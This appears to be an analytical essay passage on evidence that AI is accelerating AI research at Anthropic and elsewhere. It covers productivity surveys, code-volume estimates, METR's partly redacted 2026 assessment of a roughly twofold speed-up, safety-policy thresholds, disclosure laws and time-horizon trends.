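Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the original code 4 times faster.

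The models can be usefully compared because they all do the same task. But Anthropic cautions that the figure of 52 depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it is not a speed-up of real training. Engineers have already optimised the code that trains leading models, so there is much less left to improve. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, for example, cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. Anthropic also gives no figure for what a person could achieve in a week, so we can't tell how far beyond human ability the result is.

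Anthropic also tracks how often Claude succeeds in employees' everyday coding sessions. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two to three days.

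Another instance of Claude grades each session and counts it as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. A session with a mistake that neither the user nor the grader noticed would therefore count as a success. Employees also choose which problems to give Claude. If they learned which ones it tends to fail at and stopped giving it those, the success rate would rise without any improvement in the model. But they may also give it harder problems as they come to trust it, which would hide some of the improvement.

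The test of judgement is the most relevant to full automation, because Anthropic sees judgement as an area where people still have the advantage. From sessions between January and March 2026 in which researchers worked on open-ended problems with Claude, Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025.

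This comparison is heavily biased against the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when they were known to have gone wrong. Anthropic acknowledges this and ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice. In that test, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Suppose that one research decision in ten is a detour, and that a model beats the researcher on 64% of detours and 20% of other decisions. It would then win about 24% of the time overall. At those rates, detours would have to make up more than two-thirds of all decisions for the model to win half. The increase from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, but with only 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about ±8 percentage points.

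Anthropic thinks AI could greatly speed up progress even without ever developing good research judgement. It argues that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If Claude does nearly all of that, each researcher can direct far more work. This is plausible, but Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck and that staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue. Choosing well among those ideas may therefore matter more than it used to.

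### Staff estimates of their own uplift

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the low-value work that people take on because AI has made it easy. Anthropic still expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and developers in METR's trial had been wrong about whether AI was speeding them up.

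Earlier surveys gave lower numbers. In late 2025, employees who used Claude Opus 4.5 heavily reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. In a survey about Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, 16 employees reported uplifts from 1.3 to 8, with a median of 2 and a mean of about 2.5. The mean fell even though the model had improved, probably because different people answered. The rise to a median of 4 is harder to dismiss because it comes from 130 people, but it could also partly reflect who took part.

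METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) criticises the 16-person survey in detail. Anthropic had used that survey mainly to argue that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, so METR's criticisms are mostly about that question rather than uplift. They do not cover the later poll of 130 people.

METR thought the sample of 16 people was too small and the answer options were too coarse. The lowest probability respondents could give for the model being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%.

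The survey's framing may also have led people to give low answers. Anthropic told employees in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic sent follow-up messages only to the five people who initially gave higher answers. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of these conversations.

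These flaws would tend to make the model look less capable, while people's habit of overestimating their own speed-up would make it look more useful. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mostly because of METR's own tests and the lack of credible reports of the model automating an important field of research.

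METR would like AI companies to keep running surveys but improve them, because it considers surveys a cheap way to learn things that would be hard to find out otherwise. For example, companies could let people answer with any percentage, use neutral wording and report how long each respondent had used the model.

Even if an uplift figure is accurate, estimates differ on how much it speeds up AI progress. The system card for Mythos Preview put the acceleration "well short" of doubling the overall pace of progress. It estimated that a doubling would require an uplift of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what Anthropic had observed. Greenblatt's formula, by contrast, implies that a fourfold uplift would make progress 2.1 times faster.

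So either Anthropic's staff were not four times as productive, or extra labour is worth much less than the formula assumes, or both. An outside analyst who had talked to Anthropic employees guessed that the real uplift from Mythos Preview was about 1.55. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speed-up from coding models at 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. Around the same time, the median employee in the 16-person survey reported being twice as productive.

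### Turning code into research output

Kwa avoids self-reports by starting from the eightfold increase in code. The simplest version of the calculation treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussing results:

researcher uplift = M^β

M is how many times more code the researcher produces with AI, and β is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is 0.5, the uplift is √8, or 2.83. This assumes that AI speeds up only coding.

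The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work, but changing this makes little difference. If the elasticity is 0.5, extra code is of limited use without extra thinking, so researchers spend less of their time coding. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they must code about 23 times faster, and they can use the freed time for other work. Their uplift is 2.75. If the elasticity is 3, they spend 95% of their time coding, need to be only 4.2 times faster at it, and get an uplift of 3.07. The estimates are close partly by luck, because the effect of the elasticity nearly cancels out when M is around 7.4.

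Other assumptions matter more:

| Assumption | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|
| Basic formula | 2.83 |
| AI also makes other work 1.3 times faster | 3.22 |
| AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code | 2.33 to 2.66 |
| The same, and AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 1.84 to 2.08 |

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make research progress about 1.7 times faster with fixed compute, which is compatible with Anthropic's claim that progress had not doubled. Kwa still finds this alarming because compute is also tripling every year, and that growth does not count towards Anthropic's threshold.

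The estimate depends heavily on how much time researchers used to spend coding, and Kwa is quite unsure about the 50% figure. At 30%, the basic formula gives an uplift of 1.9, and at 70% it gives 4.3. Anthropic could narrow this range considerably by publishing how its researchers spend their time.

Most of the objections concern the value of the extra code. Nate Rush, who also works at METR, thinks Kwa infers too much from a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the useful increase is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. The basic formula would then give an uplift of only 1.6. On length, Kwa replies that code per person rose from 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025 to eight times in mid-2026. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so longer code probably explains little of the later increase.

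One reader of Kwa's analysis suspected that most of the new code was for products such as Claude Code, which help Anthropic win customers but do not directly advance research. Staff might also write more code because it is a visible measure of their work. Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly and infers that the extra code must be valuable. The reader pointed out that someone confident that code can't replace thinking would instead infer that researchers were dividing their time badly.

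Demirer and colleagues' elasticity of 0.25 gives that reversal some support, though it describes software production and a slightly different pair of inputs. In Kwa's model, even an elasticity of 0.3 would mean that Anthropic's researchers were writing code 114 times faster and spending 3.5% of their time on code. Kwa reasonably finds this implausible and concludes that the elasticity must be higher. But the elasticity could also be low if much of the code is nearly worthless.

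Another reader, who builds software with agents, could test product ideas much faster but found good ones about as often as before. A useful suggestion from a third exchange was that researchers could settle the question of code length by asking an AI to delete every unnecessary line from samples of human and AI code, without changing what the code does, and comparing how much of each is left.

### Work that Claude leads

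In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to track how much AI research and development AI itself does, how well people can oversee and intervene in what AI agents do, and how companies allocate their computing power. Anthropic published a snapshot of all three for its own work.

Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. Chan and colleagues describe this as work that AI completes autonomously with only high-level human supervision. They report that the share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

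This measure is closer than a share of code to what the first part of the test for a reference case requires, because it is meant to cover research as well as programming. But the result depends on how tasks are weighted. If every task counted equally, a hundred small bug fixes could outweigh the decision to change a model's architecture. Weighting tasks by how much they affected the next model would give a very different result.

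The share doesn't translate directly into speed either. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go about 35% faster (1/0.74). The true gain would be larger if AI also helped with the other 74%, which it surely does, and smaller if some of the 26% was work nobody would otherwise have done. Extrapolating from a five-month rise is also risky, since the remaining tasks are probably the hardest to hand over.

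Figures on computing power could be even more useful for takeoff models if they separate the chips that run AI researchers from the chips that run experiments. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its internal risk teams to monitor these measurements. That would help with the last part of the test, which requires that outsiders be able to check the data.

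### Why the companies' figures don't line up

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. OpenAI's figure for mid-August was 3.1. The two figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's covers its research organisation, while Anthropic's covers the whole company, including people who sell its products and process its contracts. The companies may also count agents differently.

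The amount of work an agent does in an hour varies. A better model might finish a task in half the time, which would lower the ratio even though AI was doing just as much work. Some of the agents' output may also go unused. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff have started building tools to keep track of the output.

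Success rates are even harder to compare. Anthropic does not count a session as a success if an employee has to correct Claude partway through, while OpenAI counts tasks that succeeded with human help. OpenAI also leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and sorts tasks by how long they would take a person rather than by how open-ended they are.

Anthropic has published no equivalent for some of OpenAI's other figures. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year. This is a rare clue to how much AI companies spend on AI labour, the figure that Cunningham and colleagues most needed. However, customer prices are not OpenAI's own costs, and a median is not enough to work out the total.

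OpenAI also noticed that its researchers were asking each other for less help. Posts declined in one of its main internal channels for technical support, and one team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments. This evidence is modest, but it does not depend on anyone's estimate of their own productivity. It suggests that agents have eased a bottleneck, at least in troubleshooting. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than its individual measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

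Google has published much less. In a statement that Chan and colleagues quote, the company says it uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". That could describe an engineer who accepts an occasional autocomplete suggestion or one who hands over whole projects to agents, so Google's use of AI can't be compared with Anthropic's 26% or OpenAI's 3.1.

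## METR's assessment inside Anthropic and what was withheld

The companies' own figures don't show how much faster their models are improving, and METR tried to measure this directly at Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a METR team studied Anthropic's internal records and interviewed about 15 employees. In conclusions published on 5 November, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't see the main support for the estimate.

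### What METR could look at

The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its data covered benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR's list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Cunningham and colleagues wished companies would publish several of these figures.

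*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their scores instead of testing them itself. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, though METR got more than it had expected. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

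METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions.

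It is unclear which way these ties would bias the result. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress might appeal to investors. But its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down, and a doubling would mean the company had reached a danger threshold in its own safety policy. METR had also publicly called Anthropic's February evidence on automated research inadequate, so it seems willing to criticise the company.

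### How METR got its ratio

The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It combines them with item response theory, a method that also underlies many school examinations. In its simplest form, the method assumes that:

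chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and the constant k determines how quickly the odds improve as ability rises. Finding the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once lets Anthropic compare models that took different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to link them.

METR then plotted each model's score against its date and fitted two straight lines, one before a break it set at October 2025 and one after. Dividing the second slope by the first gives the acceleration, which was 1.9. On METR's graph, the later line rises by roughly 29 points a year, so the earlier one must have risen by about 15. At the later rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

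METR dated each model from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, not from its public launch. This matters because a model can start helping with research as soon as staff have it. Using the internal date also makes it possible to date models that Anthropic never released.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio, 1.5 to 2.8, reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed distribution of difficulty among tasks. Across different choices, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

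The assumption about difficulty matters so much because the scale has no natural unit. Suppose a different assumption shrinks every gap at the top of the scale by 40%. The later gain of 29 points becomes about 17, the earlier gain of 15 stays the same, and the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.2, even though no model's answers have changed. Nobody has a good outside measure of usefulness, so we can't say which scale is right.

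METR based its overall conclusion on more than the AECI. Most of the team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is a rough judgement based partly on secret evidence, not a confidence interval as Mowshowitz calls it.

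When METR included models from all developers, the ratio dropped to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR for the gap. Anthropic's scores before October 2025 may have understated its models' capabilities, which would make the later rise look too steep and mean that the estimate for Anthropic should be lower. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would mainly make the comparison with other companies unreliable.

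### A faster trend or a single jump

A ratio of slopes can mislead if progress jumped once and then continued at about the same rate as before. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored far above earlier models, so a one-time jump is a serious possibility. The table gives three simplified histories, all starting at a rate of 15 points a year.

| What happened | Gain in the first year | Gain in the second year |
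|---|---|---|
| Faster trend and no jump | 29 | 29 |
| Jump of 5 points, then 1.6 times the old rate | 29 | 24 |
| Jump of 14 points, then the old rate | 29 | 15 |

All three histories reach the same score after a year but differ in how they get there and what comes next. Models that follow the jump are therefore the most informative, which is why Anthropic's internal models help. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos with no change in the trend, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Adding recent internal models also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

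The middle row of the table is harder to rule out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways. One version, with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, fitted the points quite well. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect research raised the figure to 1.69. The user suspects that the acceleration was around 1.5 for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2.

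These are fits by eye to a small number of points, so the second decimal place means little, but they show that the same scores are compatible with a noticeably smaller change in the trend. The internal models may also add less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. Two of them share dates with public models and score within 1.7 points of them, which is about three weeks of progress at the new rate. dprkay takes each pair to be two versions of the same underlying model, which would make each pair close to a single data point counted twice.

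Another of these plots leaves out the Mythos models and shows the rest improving by almost 35 points a year, faster than the Mythos models. That can't last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. One explanation is that Anthropic trains its smaller models on the outputs of Mythos, which lets them catch up quickly. If so, part of the steep recent trend is temporary.

The most interesting objection is about the cause of the faster trend, not whether it exists. In 2024, developers began large-scale training of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that reasoning models showed a one-off jump and also improved about two to three times as fast as other models. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, that the industry's 2024 speed-up was really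 a speed-up at OpenAI. Anthropic's scores did not start rising faster until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled.

On this account, each company sped up once, when its large-scale reasoning training took off, and Anthropic did so later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because agents were not good enough then. This account would also explain why METR's figure for all developers is lower, at 1.4, since OpenAI's speed-up would already have raised the industry's trend before October 2025.

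Reasoning training seems a strong explanation for why the trend changed when it did, and METR thinks factors other than AI were probably important in late 2025. It is less clear that reasoning training explains the pace a year later. If it explains everything, OpenAI should not have sped up a second time in 2026, and OpenAI's own data could show whether it did.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

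METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate subjective and very uncertain. The 80% is a share of the increase in speed, not of all progress. If Anthropic's rate of progress has gone from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and everything else for 0.2. Without AI's contribution, the rate would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2).

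The scores alone are enough to estimate the slope, but working out how much of it AI caused requires an estimate of how Anthropic would have done without AI, which nobody can observe. Over the same months, the company hired more people, gained experience with reasoning training and adopted better models. These changes also affect each other, since better models bring in revenue that pays for more researchers. Some of the effect of hiring is therefore arguably an indirect effect of AI.

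METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Compute kept growing, but steady growth can explain only a steady rise in scores, not an accelerating one. dprkay raises the slightly different question of whether this also rules out a jump from one unusually large training run. The answer may be in the training compute figures, which only METR and Anthropic have seen.

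The researchers METR interviewed gave different explanations. One said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A researcher whom METR calls L favoured a non-AI factor that is redacted in the published quotations. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that staff had no consensus on AI's contribution and that METR had no decisive evidence about it.

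A better coding agent helps only with models still in development, and dprkay guesses that improvements to pretraining take three to six months to show up in scores. AI is therefore unlikely to have caused much of the change in late 2025, because it would have had to start helping in the first half of that year, when METR's trial found that AI slowed programmers down. Anthropic has also said that human research, without significant help from AI, produced the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview, but that it could not publish the details.

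Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR as saying that several things started the acceleration but AI now keeps it going, which would explain how AI could be responsible for most of it by October 2026. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.) This explanation makes sense if a new training method provides large gains at first and then runs out of easy improvements, because progress would slow down again unless something else, such as AI labour, replaced those gains. METR's reasons for believing that this has happened are redacted.

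Cotra also works out how much more productive researchers must have become if AI really has doubled overall progress. Part of that progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from training compute, whose growth has not sped up. If each used to supply half, algorithms must now improve three times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, researchers' productivity must rise by roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about six- to ninefold. Cotra uses a slightly wider range, four- to ninefold, then raises it to about tenfold because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

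Tenfold is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported in informal Slack polls, though METR rightly treats those polls as very loose evidence. Other estimates fit less well. Kwa's central estimate, based on the growth in Anthropic's code, was a 2.5-fold uplift, with research about 1.7 times as fast. On the same assumptions about training compute, overall progress would be about 1.35 to 1.5 times as fast, near the low end of what METR would find unsurprising. Anthropic had suggested in April that doubling progress would take an uplift of around 40-fold.

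The estimates describe different months, and AI improved in between. Kwa's data, for example, end in mid-2026. Even so, a takeoff model would give very different forecasts depending on whether a doubling requires an uplift of 5, 10 or 40.

### Why the truth could be higher or lower

METR says its estimate of the acceleration could be too low or too high. The true figure could be higher if AI is closer to automating the research than METR realised. It could be lower if other factors explain more of the change, if Anthropic fitted its models too closely to the benchmarks, or if Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. Models are also approaching the maximum scores on the benchmarks.

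The phrase "well-specified tasks" also limits the claim. The AECI consists mostly of problems with checkable answers, and METR considers the link to broader ability uncertain. A model might improve twice as fast at passing tests but much more slowly at deciding which experiments are worth running.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training fully autonomously, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could come soon. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is one of the most relevant for a takeoff model. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, so readers can't tell which bottlenecks METR considered or how it ruled them out.

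### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was removed. METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing the redacted information, so it included a table of what it could and could not discuss. The topics it could not discuss include important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

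Modellers have been estimating almost exactly these quantities from chess engines and small training runs. METR has seen Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, but modellers must still choose among published values that differ several-fold.

Anthropic described the aim of the redactions as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that the information was commercially sensitive and could be useful to competitors.

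This argument justifies some redactions better than others. A description of a new training method could help a competitor copy it. A statement that algorithmic efficiency had grown by some multiple in a year would reveal much less, although competitors might learn from it that a large improvement is possible and start looking for it. Outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic redacted the right things without seeing the redacted text.

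METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning. It said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". That judgement deserves some weight because METR knew the data, had no financial stake in the answer and, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected substantial acceleration. But even those who saw everything had to rely on expert judgement. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Publishing the evidence would therefore not have settled the matter, but it would have let other researchers argue for a different interpretation.

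### Anthropic's threshold for acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that, under the version in force since July 2026, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

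Anthropic can meet the policy's threshold before any doubling happens, because an expected doubling is enough. AI only has to be a plausible cause, not a proven one. But the threshold is relative to the fastest sustained earlier rate, while METR's baseline was the rate over the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had once sustained 18 points a year instead of 15, for example, a current rate of 29 would be only 1.6 times as fast. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, but METR measured well-specified tasks.

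The threshold fills a gap that METR identified in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. That report addressed whether AI could fully automate research, and METR objected that it ignored the possibility of substantial acceleration well before full automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the report relied heavily on material the public could not see, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

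In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that it was plausible the overall acceleration exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

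The public wording was "less than two", which a reader could easily have taken to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was about whether the threshold had been crossed. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

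Anthropic's position then changed within about a week. In the first days of November, it wrote in the S-1 filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and the next day Cotra wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

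This last statement is compatible with METR's estimate but does not confirm it. Anthropic could agree that progress has doubled and still doubt that AI is the main cause, or it could think the true figure is 1.7 and expect it to pass 2 soon. A company has a legal duty not to mislead investors in such a filing, so the admission deserves to be taken seriously, but anyone using it to calibrate a takeoff model would be relying on a well-informed company's forecast rather than a measurement.

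### What laws and outside assessors would reveal

New disclosure laws will probably not fill the gap. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) summarises the two main ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

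Under these laws, the public can read a company's threshold for acceleration, if it has one, and compare the company's statements with it. A company that hid a serious accident would risk a fine, but a year of unusually fast research would not count as an accident. Neither law requires a company to publish its algorithmic efficiency, its spending on AI labour or how much faster its models are improving. SB 53 does require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but those summaries are confidential. The law also allows companies to redact trade secrets from what they publish.

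Illinois goes further and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could notice a discrepancy like the one between the two versions of Anthropic's August report, but readers might still not learn the underlying numbers. The most important generations of models may also have been superseded by 2028.

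Voluntary access currently reveals more. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

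Permanent access would let METR repeat its measurement with each new model, which would help distinguish a lasting trend from a jump. Access to both companies could also let METR compare them by the same method. But companies that grant access voluntarily can withdraw it, and they keep control over the details, including what counts as "narrow", which could mean a few technical terms or, as in November, most of the best evidence.

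### The assessment against the five-part test

The assessment only partly meets the first requirement, a documented AI share of the work on a successor. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, but METR's 80% is a share of the acceleration, not the work. METR published no breakdown by stage of training, so we don't know whether AI mostly helped with pretraining, with later training, or with the software around both.

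It covers several generations of models but doesn't compare the gain in each round with the gain in the round before. METR's main analysis fits a single straight line to everything after October 2025, which describes progress that sped up once and has kept its new pace. A takeoff model depends on whether the pace is still rising. dprkay's guess of 1.5 followed by 2 would mean that it is, but a dozen or so noisy scores aren't enough to establish this. Even a constant pace would not be reassuring, because if ideas are getting harder to find, AI has to contribute more and more to maintain it.

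METR used records of the other inputs, including training compute and staff numbers, to rule out one major explanation, but readers can see only its conclusion, not the records. The improvement is close to a gain in general capability, since the AECI covers hundreds of benchmarks, and none of the published self-improvement loops changed anything nearly so broad. The remaining doubt is whether the improvement extends to work that has no checkable answer.

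METR published the AECI slopes, so outsiders can check them, and dprkay's plots show that this is worth doing. Outsiders can't check the parts that would make a measured speed-up evidence about a feedback loop: the attribution to AI, the estimates of algorithmic progress and the search for bottlenecks.

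## Trends in task length, capability scores and pretraining loss

Most of what METR saw inside Anthropic is secret, but anyone can look at how quickly AI models improve. If AI is speeding up AI research, models should eventually improve faster. Three published series go back far enough to check this: the length of task that models can complete, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and pretraining loss. Progress sped up in all three, but at different times, and each speedup has at least one plausible cause other than AI doing the research.

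### Task length

METR estimates a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, recording which tasks the model completes, and fitting a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR originally estimated that this length doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's 2026 update, reports that it doubled about every four months (eightfold a year) across models from 2024 and 2025, and every three months (16-fold a year) across the 2025 models alone.

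The commentary predicts that the faster pace will be temporary. Around 2024, developers began to make heavy use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at problems. They could scale this up very quickly only until it took a large part of their computing power. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would make horizons about ten times as long as the old trend predicts, putting them roughly two years ahead of it. Growth could then return to its old rate from that higher level. Until it slowed, the data would look the same as at the start of a lasting acceleration.

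Horizons measured at 80% reliability, a stricter standard than 50%, give some support to this. One reader of the commentary pointed out that the 80% horizon barely moved after GPT-4, rose quickly as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to its earlier slope after o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% reliability but on it at 80%. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the model's horizon at 14 hours for 50% but only one hour for 80%. The two horizons used to rise together, so the recent divergence is suspicious. Models may have become more erratic on long tasks, or the 50% figures may be very noisy because METR has few long tasks to test models on.

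That shortage became acute with Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon METR could only put at 16 hours or more. According to Todd, the longest task in the set takes a person 30 hours, while the model's scores on other benchmarks suggest a horizon of about 40 hours. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% beyond the data, at a point determined by a handful of results. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The series is therefore least precise for 2026, the year when AI is most likely to have started speeding up research.

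The earlier doubling times look solid. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, though sometimes only a few people attempted the task and none succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is more stable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the trend's slope. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, they would have finished sooner than typical experts, and the true trend would be even steeper. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

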